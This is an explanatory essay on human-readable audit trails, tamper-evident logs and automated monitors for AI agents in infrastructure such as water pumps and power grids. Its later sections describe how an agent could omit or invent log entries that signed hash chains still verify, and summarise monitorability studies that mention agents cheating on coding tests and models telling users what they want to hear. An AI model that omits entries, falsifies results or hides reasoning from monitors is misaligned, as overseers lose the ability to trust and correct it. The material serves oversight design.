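# Human-readable audit trails and the assurance of AI in critical infrastructure

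## Infrastructure control, machine interfaces and audit trails

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what a system received, decided and did. These records have become more important in power grids, water works, railways and other essential services, where AI systems now advise the people in charge and in some cases send commands themselves. One proposal for keeping these systems under human control would have them act only through logged exchanges that people can read. The usual alternative is a machine-to-machine interface, through which programs exchange commands or data in a format made for machines, whether or not anyone logs the traffic. The better arrangement for oversight depends a good deal on the plant, how fast it runs and what the oversight is for.

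### From the sensor to the head office

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller calculates a correction from the reading and a setpoint, or target value, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. Loops can be nested, so that the result of one supplies the setpoint of another. Cycles last from milliseconds to minutes, and in a closed loop no person takes part in individual cycles.

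Operators supervise the control loops through screens called human-machine interfaces, where they watch the process and change setpoints. Where equipment is spread across a city or region, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system links it to a control centre. The centre's server polls each field site for readings at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends new setpoints as needed. At each site, a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, usually runs the local loops. A database called a data historian stores the readings.

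The Purdue model is a widely used scheme for arranging industrial networks into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with US and foreign partner agencies, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
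| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Mostly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems and operators' screens for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data historians, production management systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
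| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Ordinary office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

The AI at Levels 0 to 3 is typically a set of predictive models trained on plant data. Large language models are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant.

NIST advises operators to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels of the network can connect. A machine at Level 4 then has no direct route to anything at Level 2 or below. Some operators install a unidirectional gateway, which lets traffic through in only one direction. Where firewalls are set this way, commands from an AI agent on the business network can reach a valve only through intermediate machines, and the operator can log or refuse them at each one.

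Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Designers have traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one would not disable the other. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate.

### How long a person has

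A protective relay on the power grid senses a short circuit and trips a breaker. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, a white paper for the US Department of Energy (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021), gives the relay's decision time as about 5 milliseconds, or 2 in the newest designs. *Electric Grid Control Algorithms Open Problems*, a 2009 slide deck, gives 100 milliseconds for fault protection. Nobody can review a decision at that speed. Engineers choose the relay's settings beforehand, and afterwards they can study the waveform recording that a digital relay can store.

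Remedial action schemes work on a similar principle over much longer distances. Engineers study in advance what would happen if a particular line failed and decide on a response, which the operator "arms" when conditions require it. On the intertie that carries power from the Pacific Northwest to California, the scheme responds to a line failure by cutting hydroelectric generation in the north and tripping aqueduct pumps in the south. The sequence can include a braking resistor that absorbs 1,400 megawatts, typically for half a second. People approve these actions ahead of time, for a whole class of events.

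Frequency control is slower. Each generator's governor responds on its own to changes in grid frequency, while a control-centre program recalculates the balance of supply and demand, typically every four seconds, and adjusts selected generators. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, a trade-press overview, lists both as automatic and gives response times of 15 to 30 seconds for the governors and 200 seconds for the control-centre program. The 200 seconds is how long a correction takes. An operator has time to notice a problem at this level, but hardly enough to vet each adjustment.

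Checking a decision before it takes effect becomes realistic only at the scale of minutes. According to lecture notes from RCET, an Indian engineering college, economic dispatch, which shares load among generators at least cost, happens every 5 to 10 minutes. EEPower gives a timescale of 15 minutes for restoring reserves, which happens on request. Dagle and Schoenwald also describe operators supervising the re-dispatch of generation. Planning allows even more time. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out that air traffic planners balance flights against controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which gives them ample time to review automated recommendations.

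Fast control on the grid is generally local and automatic, while wide-area control is slow and involves people. This division may not last. Dagle and Schoenwald expect networked sensors and fast power electronics to make wide-area control feasible on timescales from under a second to tens of seconds. That would automate decisions over a span where people now have at least some chance to intervene.

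Waiting for a person also does less harm in some systems than in others. Dagle and Schoenwald write that if the grid's central control lost all communication, power plants would keep running at their last assigned setpoints, with the risk growing the longer the loss lasted. If a relay needed a person's permission to act, the fault current would destroy equipment during the wait.

### Forty pumps

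A hypothetical but realistic water utility uses an AI agent to set the speeds of 40 pumps, with one decision per pump every five minutes. A local controller holds each pump at the last speed the agent set, so the agent's role is supervisory, at Level 2 or 3 of the Purdue model. If the agent ran on a language model, it would operate closer to the machinery than CISA says such models usually do.

With one decision every five minutes, an operator has plenty of time to consider a single pump, but 40 pumps at that rate produce 480 decisions an hour, or 11,520 a day. At 15 seconds each, reading an hour's decisions would take two hours, and questioning any of them would take longer.

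Suppose that at five past two the agent slows pump 12. The same command can take three forms.

**A number in a register.** Modbus is a common industrial protocol in which a device keeps its settings in numbered memory slots, or registers. Leaving out the addressing and error-checking that surround it, the command is six bytes:

`0C 06 00 01 01 A9`

In order, these mean device 12, "write one register", register 1, value 425.

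**A labelled record with units.**

`14:05:00 | pump-agent v3.2 | pump 12 | speed setpoint | 45.0 Hz to 42.5 Hz | accepted`

An audit trail entry can include a sentence giving the reason for an action, such as "Slowing pump 12 from 45 to 42.5 Hz because the reservoir it feeds is 92% full and demand usually falls after two o'clock."

The last two are human-readable records, which means a trained person can understand them without decoding tools. The hertz figure is the frequency of the current driving the motor, which governs its speed. Anyone with the manual for the pump's drive can translate the bytes into part of the labelled record, because the manual lists register 1 as the speed in tenths of a hertz. The six bytes don't include the old speed, the version of the agent or the fact that the drive accepted the command, so the logging system has to collect these elsewhere.

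The sentence adds a reason but omits the exact time. An operator can check in the historian whether the reservoir was 92% full, but it is much harder to establish whether the level influenced the agent's choice. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that offer testable evidence about why a system acted from narratives that merely rationalise the outcome. The sentence about the reservoir could be either. A language model may also leave a reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, which is different from a reason written for the operator.

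### Logged, readable, approved

The six bytes can be audited. Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic, keeps a Modbus log of each request's time, connection, unit number and function name, so the reader sees a named operation instead of `06`. Another Zeek script generates an event whenever a register's value changes. An add-on package for Zeek, *ICSNPP-Modbus*, supplies four more logs, one of them a detailed record of the traffic. With these tools and the drive's manual, the utility could record every command to all 40 pumps and translate any of them months later.

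The same is true of other industrial protocols. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industrial Control Systems Network Protocol Parsers* began with four protocols, including Modbus, and covered 14 by March 2025, according to *Navigating the Noise* (2025) by the network security company Corelight. Corelight built the parsers into its own product and promptly saw huge spikes in log volume. Gathering the record is evidently easier than searching it.

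Three properties of an exchange can vary independently: whether anyone logs it, whether a person can read it, and whether a person must approve it before it takes effect. People arguing about AI and machine interfaces tend to conflate these properties, but some possible arrangements for pump 12 show that they are separate.

| Arrangement | Logged | Readable | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus command on an unmonitored network | No | No | No |
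| Modbus command that Zeek records and an engineer can translate | Yes | After translation | No |
| Two AI agents settle the speed in plain English and nobody stores the messages | No | Yes | No |
| A prompt asks the operator to confirm 42.5 Hz, but the system keeps no record | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent files a labelled record and waits for the operator to accept it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A utility that moved from the first row to the last would probably see better oversight, but it could not tell which of the three changes had produced it. The second row is the fairer comparison for a readable channel, because it keeps the machine interface and still leaves an audit trail. That trail cannot include anything the agent never sent, such as a reason.

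Translating the numbers afterwards also depends on someone having documented what they mean. Modbus has a public specification and the drive has a manual, but latent communication, in which AI models exchange internal numerical states instead of text, has no such documentation. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that latent communication is harder for people to interpret and audit.

### What oversight has to do

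Overseeing the pumps means stopping bad actions, detecting faults, reconstructing events and assigning responsibility. These tasks require different things from a record at different times.

A log alone cannot stop a bad command from reaching pump 12. That requires a check between the agent and the drive, and at 480 commands an hour the checking will mostly be automatic. The obvious candidate is a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on the AI system's commands that is enforced independently of the system. The utility might allow speeds between 25 and 50 Hz and send any command outside that range to an operator, who would then review a handful of requests instead of thousands. The envelope would still allow a command for 42.5 Hz, which is well within the range, even if that were the wrong speed.

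Detection has to catch such errors. If the agent runs several pumps a little too slowly all afternoon, every command stays within the limits while a reservoir gradually empties. To spot this, a person or program has to read the log within hours. The reader could be a monitor, which is a program, often another AI model, that checks an AI system's records and flags suspected problems. Prose may not help a monitor much, since falling levels and low speeds already appear in the numerical data. The wording may matter more to the operator who has to decide how to respond to the flag.

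Investigators have more time after an incident, so completeness matters more than speed. Suppose the level sensor had stuck at 92% while the reservoir drained. The Modbus log would show the agent writing 425 to register 1, and the agent's English sentence would repeat the false reading. To find the cause, investigators need both the inputs and the commands, recorded on synchronized clocks, and an independent measurement such as the flow out of the reservoir. Old equipment can leave gaps in this record because, NIST warns, many legacy devices lack basic features such as error logging.

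Assigning responsibility also requires knowing who or what issued a command. Al-Refai and colleagues define accountability as the ability to reconstruct actions and decisions and assign them to responsible people or components. They ask for traceable use of tools, versioned policies and documented routes for human override. The six bytes sent to pump 12 identify the device that receives the command but not who or what sent it. Zeek's connection record narrows the sender down to a computer. If the agent and a maintenance engineer both work through the same server, the utility cannot tell from the log which of them slowed the pump.

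## How a record helps oversight and what its construction can guarantee

A log can help prevent harm from a bad command to one of the 40 pumps only if five steps succeed. The logging system has to record the command, and the entry has to be accurate. Someone then has to read the entry, recognize the problem, and act before the reservoir runs low. If any step fails, the utility has at best a record of the harm.

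### The chance that a log prevents harm

Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives a rough estimate of how useful a log is. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from a plant.

| Step | Ordinary log | Readers directed to suspect entries | Directed readers, and suspect commands wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System captures the event | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Entry is accurate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
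| Someone reads it | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The reader understands it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The reader acts in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of preventing the harm | about 7% | about 25% | about 51% |

If one command in a thousand is harmful, there would be 11 or 12 harmful commands among the 11,520 issued each day. With the ordinary log, readers would stop fewer than one of these a day. Directing readers to suspicious entries would stop about three, and making those commands wait for approval would stop about six.

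Better record-keeping alone helps very little. Perfect capture and accuracy (both 1.0) raise the result for the ordinary arrangement only from 7.1% to 7.5%. The large gains come from choosing what people read and giving them time to respond. Even with both, the result is only about 50%, mainly because readers still misunderstand four in ten harmful entries. Raising understanding from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring the result to 68%.

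Multiplying the numbers is valid as long as each one applies to the harmful events that got through the earlier steps. The utility assumes independence when it estimates each step separately, from ordinary days, or when it changes one number and expects the others to stay the same.

Capture might average 99% but be much worse in a crisis, because the failure that causes a bad command can also take down the logging database. A stuck level sensor makes an entry inaccurate but normal-looking, so a program that picks out suspect entries will probably miss it. Dependence sometimes helps too, as when a low-level alarm sends operators to the log just when it is most useful, so 0.25 may be too pessimistic for slow and visible faults.

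The assumption looks weakest for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a thought experiment to compare a guard program that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and inclined to keep clicking. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that review quality can drop when requests come too often or under time pressure. If fatigue cut understanding from 0.6 to 0.2, the 51% in the table would become 17%, which is worse than directing readers and never asking for approval.

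### The reading load

The 0.25 is the 120 decisions a reader can check in an hour, at 30 seconds each, divided by the 480 made in that time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition for covering every item as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the time reviewers have. For the pumps, V × L is 240 minutes of reading per hour, and one reader has only 60. Covering everything would take four readers at all hours, or twelve eight-hour shifts a day.

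Naito argues that when the load exceeds capacity, people either leave some items unread or read each one less carefully, and catch fewer errors either way. He points to patent offices, where examiners whose promotions give them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Reading faster may therefore not help. At 15 seconds an entry, one reader covers half the decisions instead of a quarter, but if understanding drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the product of coverage and understanding doesn't change. Managers may not notice the problem, because an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch, and a month with few reported errors could mean either that the agent did well or that the readers were exhausted.

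Naito calls his condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. His main theorem, that a workload growing at a compound rate eventually overtakes linear hiring, concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A water utility, however, controls how much work its agent creates for reviewers. It could have the agent issue one plan for all 40 pumps every five minutes. A reader would then have five minutes per plan, or only 7.5 seconds per pump, but would see the pumps side by side and might notice that every pump feeding one reservoir had slowed.

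The other option is selective reading. The 0.9 in the table assumes that a program can flag nine in ten harmful entries while flagging no more than 120 entries an hour in total, which may be hard to achieve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the pumps' volume, those shares would be 188 and 142 entries an hour, both too many for one reader. These figures come from other kinds of task, so they are weak evidence about pumps, but they suggest that a utility can't work out its reading load from an agent's accuracy alone.

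### Prose, labelled data and translation

How long an entry takes to read depends partly on its form. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), natural language has one decisive advantage over latent communication, in that people can read it immediately. The survey also notes that sentences contain a lot of padding, and that meaning can get lost when sender and receiver use terms differently. "Easing off pump 12 a bit, as the reservoir is nearly full" is easy to read, but a new operator may not know how much "a bit" is or which reservoir the writer meant.

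Labelled data avoids much of this. If the entry gives a level of 92.0% and a new speed of 42.5 Hz, a program can check that the speed lies between 25 and 50 Hz, that no step exceeds 5 Hz, and that the level matches the historian. It can do this for all 480 decisions an hour. But labels can only record what their designers anticipated. If the agent slowed the pump because a maintenance note mentioned a noisy bearing, a sentence could explain that, while a fixed list of reason codes probably couldn't.

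Labels alone do not make data readable. JSON is a common text format for labelled data. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft format for agents' logs, calls JSON "human-readable" because ordinary text editors can display it. The record `{"dev":12,"reg":1,"val":425}` meets that standard, but an operator would need the drive's manual to understand it.

A message can also combine the two forms. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, includes an optional protocol in which each message has a line on the sender's state, a line of observations and one short sentence of free text. Software rejects invented quantities and unsupported coordinates. A pump agent could use the same format, giving its reason in the sentence and putting everything checkable in the labelled lines.

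A tidier proposal is to log only labelled data and translate it when somebody wants to read it. The simplest translator is a template such as "Pump [number] changed from [old speed] to [new speed] Hz". A template makes the same mistakes every time, so if its author misplaced the decimal point, every speed it reports will be wrong by a factor of ten, and a tester will probably notice on the first day.

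A language model could write something more useful, such as a summary of the whole afternoon, but its errors are harder to find. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) lists cascading misinformation from language-model rewrites among the security risks of using agentic AI in engineering. If a summary contains a wrong number and a later summary draws on it, the error moves further from the data that would expose it.

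Omissions are harder to detect automatically than wrong numbers, because a program that checks each stated number will pass a sentence that leaves out the important one. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) audited messages between AI agents, 4,992 from each of two Qwen language models, and every message obeyed the rules on format and length. Yet in discussions about an order, the temperature requirement was missing from 46 of 60 transcripts with the smaller model and 40 of 60 with the larger. The main cause was the experimenters' protocol, which gave the first speaker a planning guide of at most two facts, although three were relevant and would have fitted within the speaker's allowance. A utility that asks for a two-line summary of each hour could create the same problem without realising it.

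Translation is still worthwhile if it helps readers more than its errors hurt them. Suppose readers understand 60% of harmful entries in labelled form and would understand 75% in good prose. If 95% of the translations are faithful, the chance of understanding the true event is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. Translation would do net harm only if more than one entry in five were mistranslated. This calculation again assumes independence, but a language model may well translate worst in unusual situations.

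Translation can't supply a reason that nobody logged. It is probably safest to keep the labelled entry as the authoritative record, show any translation beside it, and store the agent's stated reason in a field marked as the agent's own words. The marking may matter more than it seems, because AI reviewers can mistake an agent's account for independent evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three AI models to examine records of coding agents' work and say what share of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own account. All three overestimated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

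### What goes into an entry

The labelled record in the pump example had a time, an agent, a command and an acknowledgement. A fuller version might look like this.

| Field | Pump 12 at five past two | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05:00.120 | Investigators can't put events in order |
| AI identity | pump-agent, control server 2 | The agent looks the same as an engineer on that server |
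| Model version | Agent v3.2, with the exact model it ran | Nobody can find other commands from a faulty version |
| Inputs | Reservoir 92.0% at 14:04:55, demand forecast falling | A bad sensor and a bad decision look alike |
| Command | Speed setpoint, 45.0 to 42.5 Hz | Nobody knows what the agent asked for |
| Limits in force | 25 to 50 Hz, rule set 7, passed | Later rule changes hide what the agent could do then |
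| Approver | Shift supervisor's standing approval for steps up to 5 Hz | Responsibility is unclear |
| Measured result | 42.5 Hz at 14:05:20, outflow down 6% | An accepted command looks like a completed one |

Published lists overlap with this one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that requires a record of the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data, the operation, the outcome of the policy check and a timestamp. The same guidance calls for the record to be made at the time of the event, not reconstructed after the work is finished. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), makes the agent's software version mandatory but the language model's identifier optional. Both seem necessary for a pump agent, because a supplier can change the underlying model without changing the agent's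 version number.

Inputs can contain personal data, so Sharif's format stores fingerprints of them instead of the raw data. Investigators can check a fingerprint against the original data if they have it, but otherwise they learn nothing from the fingerprint. Reservoir levels contain no personal data, so the utility can store the values themselves.

The limits and approver fields record the authority for an action. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that logs may show calls without recording which authority permitted them. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, each record refers to the exact version of the permission and gives the result of every rule applied. An investigator can then tell whether 42.5 Hz was within the limits on the day, even if the utility has since tightened them.

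An approval also has to cover the particular command. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an agent that emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to hold an approval naming the recipient and the attachment. The server has none, so the click doesn't count. Similarly, a supervisor's "yes, slow pump 12" would not show that anyone approved 42.5 Hz rather than 30. Zhao accepts advance approval of a defined batch, so the standing approval in the table could pass if a system other than the agent holds it.

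An entry that the system writes before acting can't include the measured result. Sharif's format handles this by marking each entry as written before, during or after the action. One pump command would then produce at least two linked entries, one with the decision and a later one with the instrument readings.

### Writing the record outside the agent's reach

Most agents write their own records. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, the only writer was the harness, the software that runs the model and calls tools for it. Such records can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. It had rejected the model's replies, for instance because they contained several calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

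As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a separate program that keeps its own log at the points where the harness exchanges messages with the model and acts on its surroundings. They then compared the record with this log, counting anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or an alteration. On a set of runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method should carry over to a control room, but the numbers may not, because the runs were short coding tasks.

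A utility may already have half of this arrangement if it uses Zeek to monitor the network between the agent and the drives, because the agent does not write Zeek's Modbus log. Every command in either log should appear in the other. Comparing them still doesn't show whether a command came from the agent or from an engineer who shares its server. Zhao's example includes the same problem with a shared email account, and he calls the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

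*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating AI agents, would put recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so if entry 6 follows entry 4, an investigator can see that entry 5 is missing. This gap would not be visible in an unnumbered log. The numbering can reveal missing entries only in channels that have a recorder.

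It also matters whether the record is written before or after the action. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that stores its decision on each agent action before it releases the answer. If the service can't store the decision, it gives no answer, and the agent's software either refuses the action or lets it run and leaves a marker. A pump whose speed change is refused stays at its last speed, which is usually harmless for a while. Shaw subjected the service to 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks. In 70 runs and 155,946 requests, no answer reached a client without a stored record.

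The service stored some decisions that had no effect. In 287 cases the client never received an answer, and in 4,548 the answer arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a recorded decision was carried out, which is another reason to log the measured result.

Writing the record first takes time. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of responses within half a second. At that rate, forty pump commands arriving together would take under a second, which would still be too slow for a protective relay.

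Finally, the separate recorders need synchronised clocks. Suppose the reservoir's low-level alarm sounds at 14:04:30 and the agent slows the pump at 14:05:00, but the agent's clock is a minute slow. The combined record then shows the command at 14:04:00, so the agent appears to have acted before the alarm when it actually ignored it. Sequence numbers preserve the order of events within one log but not between logs. Putting a shared identifier on each command partly solves this, and Shaw matched requests to records this way without relying on clocks. But the alarm has no command identifier, so synchronised clocks are still needed to tell whether it came before the command.

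### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log is one in which later changes can be detected. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, and a small change to the text gives a completely different number. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry in a standard format, the two bars mean "joined to", and SHA-256 is a common hash function that produces 64-character results. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

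A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. Each entry is a number made up of the pump number followed by the speed in tenths of a hertz, so 12425 means pump 12 at 42.5 Hz. The first entry uses 100 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Meaning | Before division by 997 | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
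| 12425 | Pump 12 to 42.5 Hz | 31 × 100 + 12425 = 15525 | 570 |
| 7400 | Pump 7 to 40.0 Hz | 31 × 570 + 7400 = 25070 | 145 |
| 12410 | Pump 12 to 41.0 Hz | 31 × 145 + 12410 = 16905 | 953 |

Now someone edits the first entry to 12450, so that pump 12 appears to have stayed at 45 Hz. A checker who repeats the calculation gets 595, but the stored hash is 570, which exposes the edit. If the editor replaces 570 with 595, the second entry's hash should become 920, but the log still has 145. If the editor corrects that too, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 53.

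An editor with full access can correct that one too, and the forged chain then passes every check. Only a copy of the old final hash, 953, kept somewhere the editor can't reach, would reveal the forgery. The same limit applies to real hash functions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chained log for agents' permissions, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash would expose a rewrite of the whole table.

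The toy function has a weakness that SHA-256 is designed to avoid. Pump 13 at 42.2 Hz, encoded as 13422, has the same hash as the genuine first entry, so an editor could replace that entry without leaving a trace. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

Cutting entries off the end of the chain is easier than editing them. If the third entry is removed, the chain ends at 145 and every remaining link is still correct. A witness who already holds 953 would notice the removal, so many systems publish or timestamp a checkpoint, a single hash that stands for a batch of entries, at regular intervals. Entries added since the last checkpoint don't have this protection. Shaw's exports had up to several hundred such entries at a time, which would cover most of an hour for the pumps.

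### Signatures and provenance

Anyone who can write to the log can compute a hash chain, so the chain doesn't identify who made it. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to produce a value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data. If the utility signs the hash 953, a forger whose altered log produces 53 also needs the private key to sign the new hash.

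In AGTP-LOG, a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that runs the log holds the key that signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own trail, but the platform's operator still could. A log kept within the operator's own systems can make tampering evident, but according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) it does not remove the need to trust the operator. An outside timestamping service or a public log reduces that need, at least for entries it has already received.

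Some schemes use signatures to link a finished product to the AI work behind it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a scheme of the same name for software that AI agents help to write. The scheme records each agent session, including prompts, reasoning traces, tool calls and replies. When the work is finished, a program outside the agent's reach creates a signed statement about the result, typically a code commit (a saved set of changes). The statement must name the harness, an accountable owner, the start and end times and the outcome. It can also list the models, tools, reviewers and session logs, with a hash for each log.

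A gate then checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the right commit and recalculates the hash of every log. If the statement is missing or a log has changed, the gate blocks the release. The collection is also searchable, so if a model version turns out to be faulty, the company can look up everything that version was used on. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from operating them.

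For a utility, this approach suits changes to control software better than pump commands. The utility can hold back new code until the evidence for it is complete, but a pump setpoint takes effect within seconds. The utility could sign a statement about each hour of pumping, but only after the water had moved.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

Kainan and Hershman state that a valid signature does not show that the claims in a record are true or that the record includes every relevant fact. If a stuck sensor reports a false reservoir level of 92%, that entry can be signed like any other. Dai and colleagues showed the same for deliberate falsehoods. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs and protected the falsehoods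 from later editing.

In a harder version of the test, they changed a failing software test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the record, so the half of the ledger that held the model's messages also contained the false result. The other half logged the test program's own exit code, which contradicted the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. At the reservoir, the outflow reading would provide the same check, and cryptography can't replace it.

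Completeness is a separate problem. Shaw weakened the test service so that its database confirmed each record before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, and every chain still verified. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That seems right for entries that a checkpoint already covers, but it can't hold for commands that were never logged.

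Zhao proves a version of this point by comparing two possible afternoons. On one, the agent sends two commands, both within limits. On the other, it sends the same two and a third that breaks the limits, but leaves the third out of its log. The signed logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both afternoons. Whether that verdict is "all commands were within limits" or "a command broke the limits", it would be wrong for one of them. The only sound answer is that the log can't show whether a command broke the limits. Better signatures don't help, because they would also be identical.

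The proof assumes that the agent may omit entries and that any independent record, if there is one, is accurate. It also shows that the utility can disprove the claim that every command was within limits with a single authenticated command outside them, but needs evidence that no command went unrecorded to support it, such as a gateway that every command must pass through. Zeek's log would serve only if there were no other route to the drives, because Zeek can't record commands that an engineer sends from a laptop plugged straight into pump 12.

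## Experiments with automated monitors and machine messages

Even a complete and authentic log has to be read. At 480 pump decisions an hour, an automated monitor will usually read it first. If the pump agent runs on a language model, the utility can give the monitor the agent's reasoning trace as well as its commands. A trace can be misleading, so its value depends on how much more the monitor catches by reading it.

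### What the monitor reads

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, spanning 24 test environments, that the AI company built to measure monitorability. OpenAI defines this as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, whether misconduct, such as cheating on a test, or something harmless, such as which theorem a model used in a proof. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor can infer more from the same record and some agents leave records that are harder to interpret.

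In each test, an agent does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read. For pump 12, the versions would look like this.

| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Pump 12 at five past two |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The reasoning trace | "Reservoir nearly full, demand falls after two, so slow the pump" |
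| Actions only | Commands, their results and the final answer | Speed setpoint, 45.0 to 42.5 Hz, accepted |
| Full context | All of the above | Both |

The actions-only monitor is a reasonable stand-in for a program that reads a machine interface's log, because software can already parse the commands. If the other monitors do better, it is probably because the trace contains information that the commands don't, not because prose is easier to read than data.

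The tests come in three types. In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions. Experts list these beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict something that the output can confirm, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The agent must have cheated if its code passes tests that are impossible to pass honestly.

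OpenAI scores the monitors with a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the formula:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags every case, or none, scores zero.

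A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms. One that catches 90% of harmful commands and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.81. If 11 or 12 of the day's 11,520 pump commands were harmful, it would catch about ten of them and raise about 1,150 false alarms, or 48 an hour. A monitor that caught every harmful command but cleared only 81% of the rest would also score 0.81, but it would raise 91 false alarms an hour. One reader could review either number of alarms, but in both cases more than 99% of them would be false.

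### Reasoning against actions

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors reading the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors reading only actions and final outputs. Most of the leading models in the study were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. The clearest exception was on a test called Scruples, where monitorability was very low. This test looks for signs in the trace that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

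Longer traces were easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer, and in a test with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, the extra reasoning helped more if they could read the trace. A utility that wants to spend more on checking would therefore get more from that spending if it kept the traces.

OpenAI also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and rewards strengthen the behavior that worked. In two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out a decline with much more training.

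Larger models also seem harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the trace. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and found that, at equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation or a slight loss of capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The exact size of this tax is uncertain, since OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

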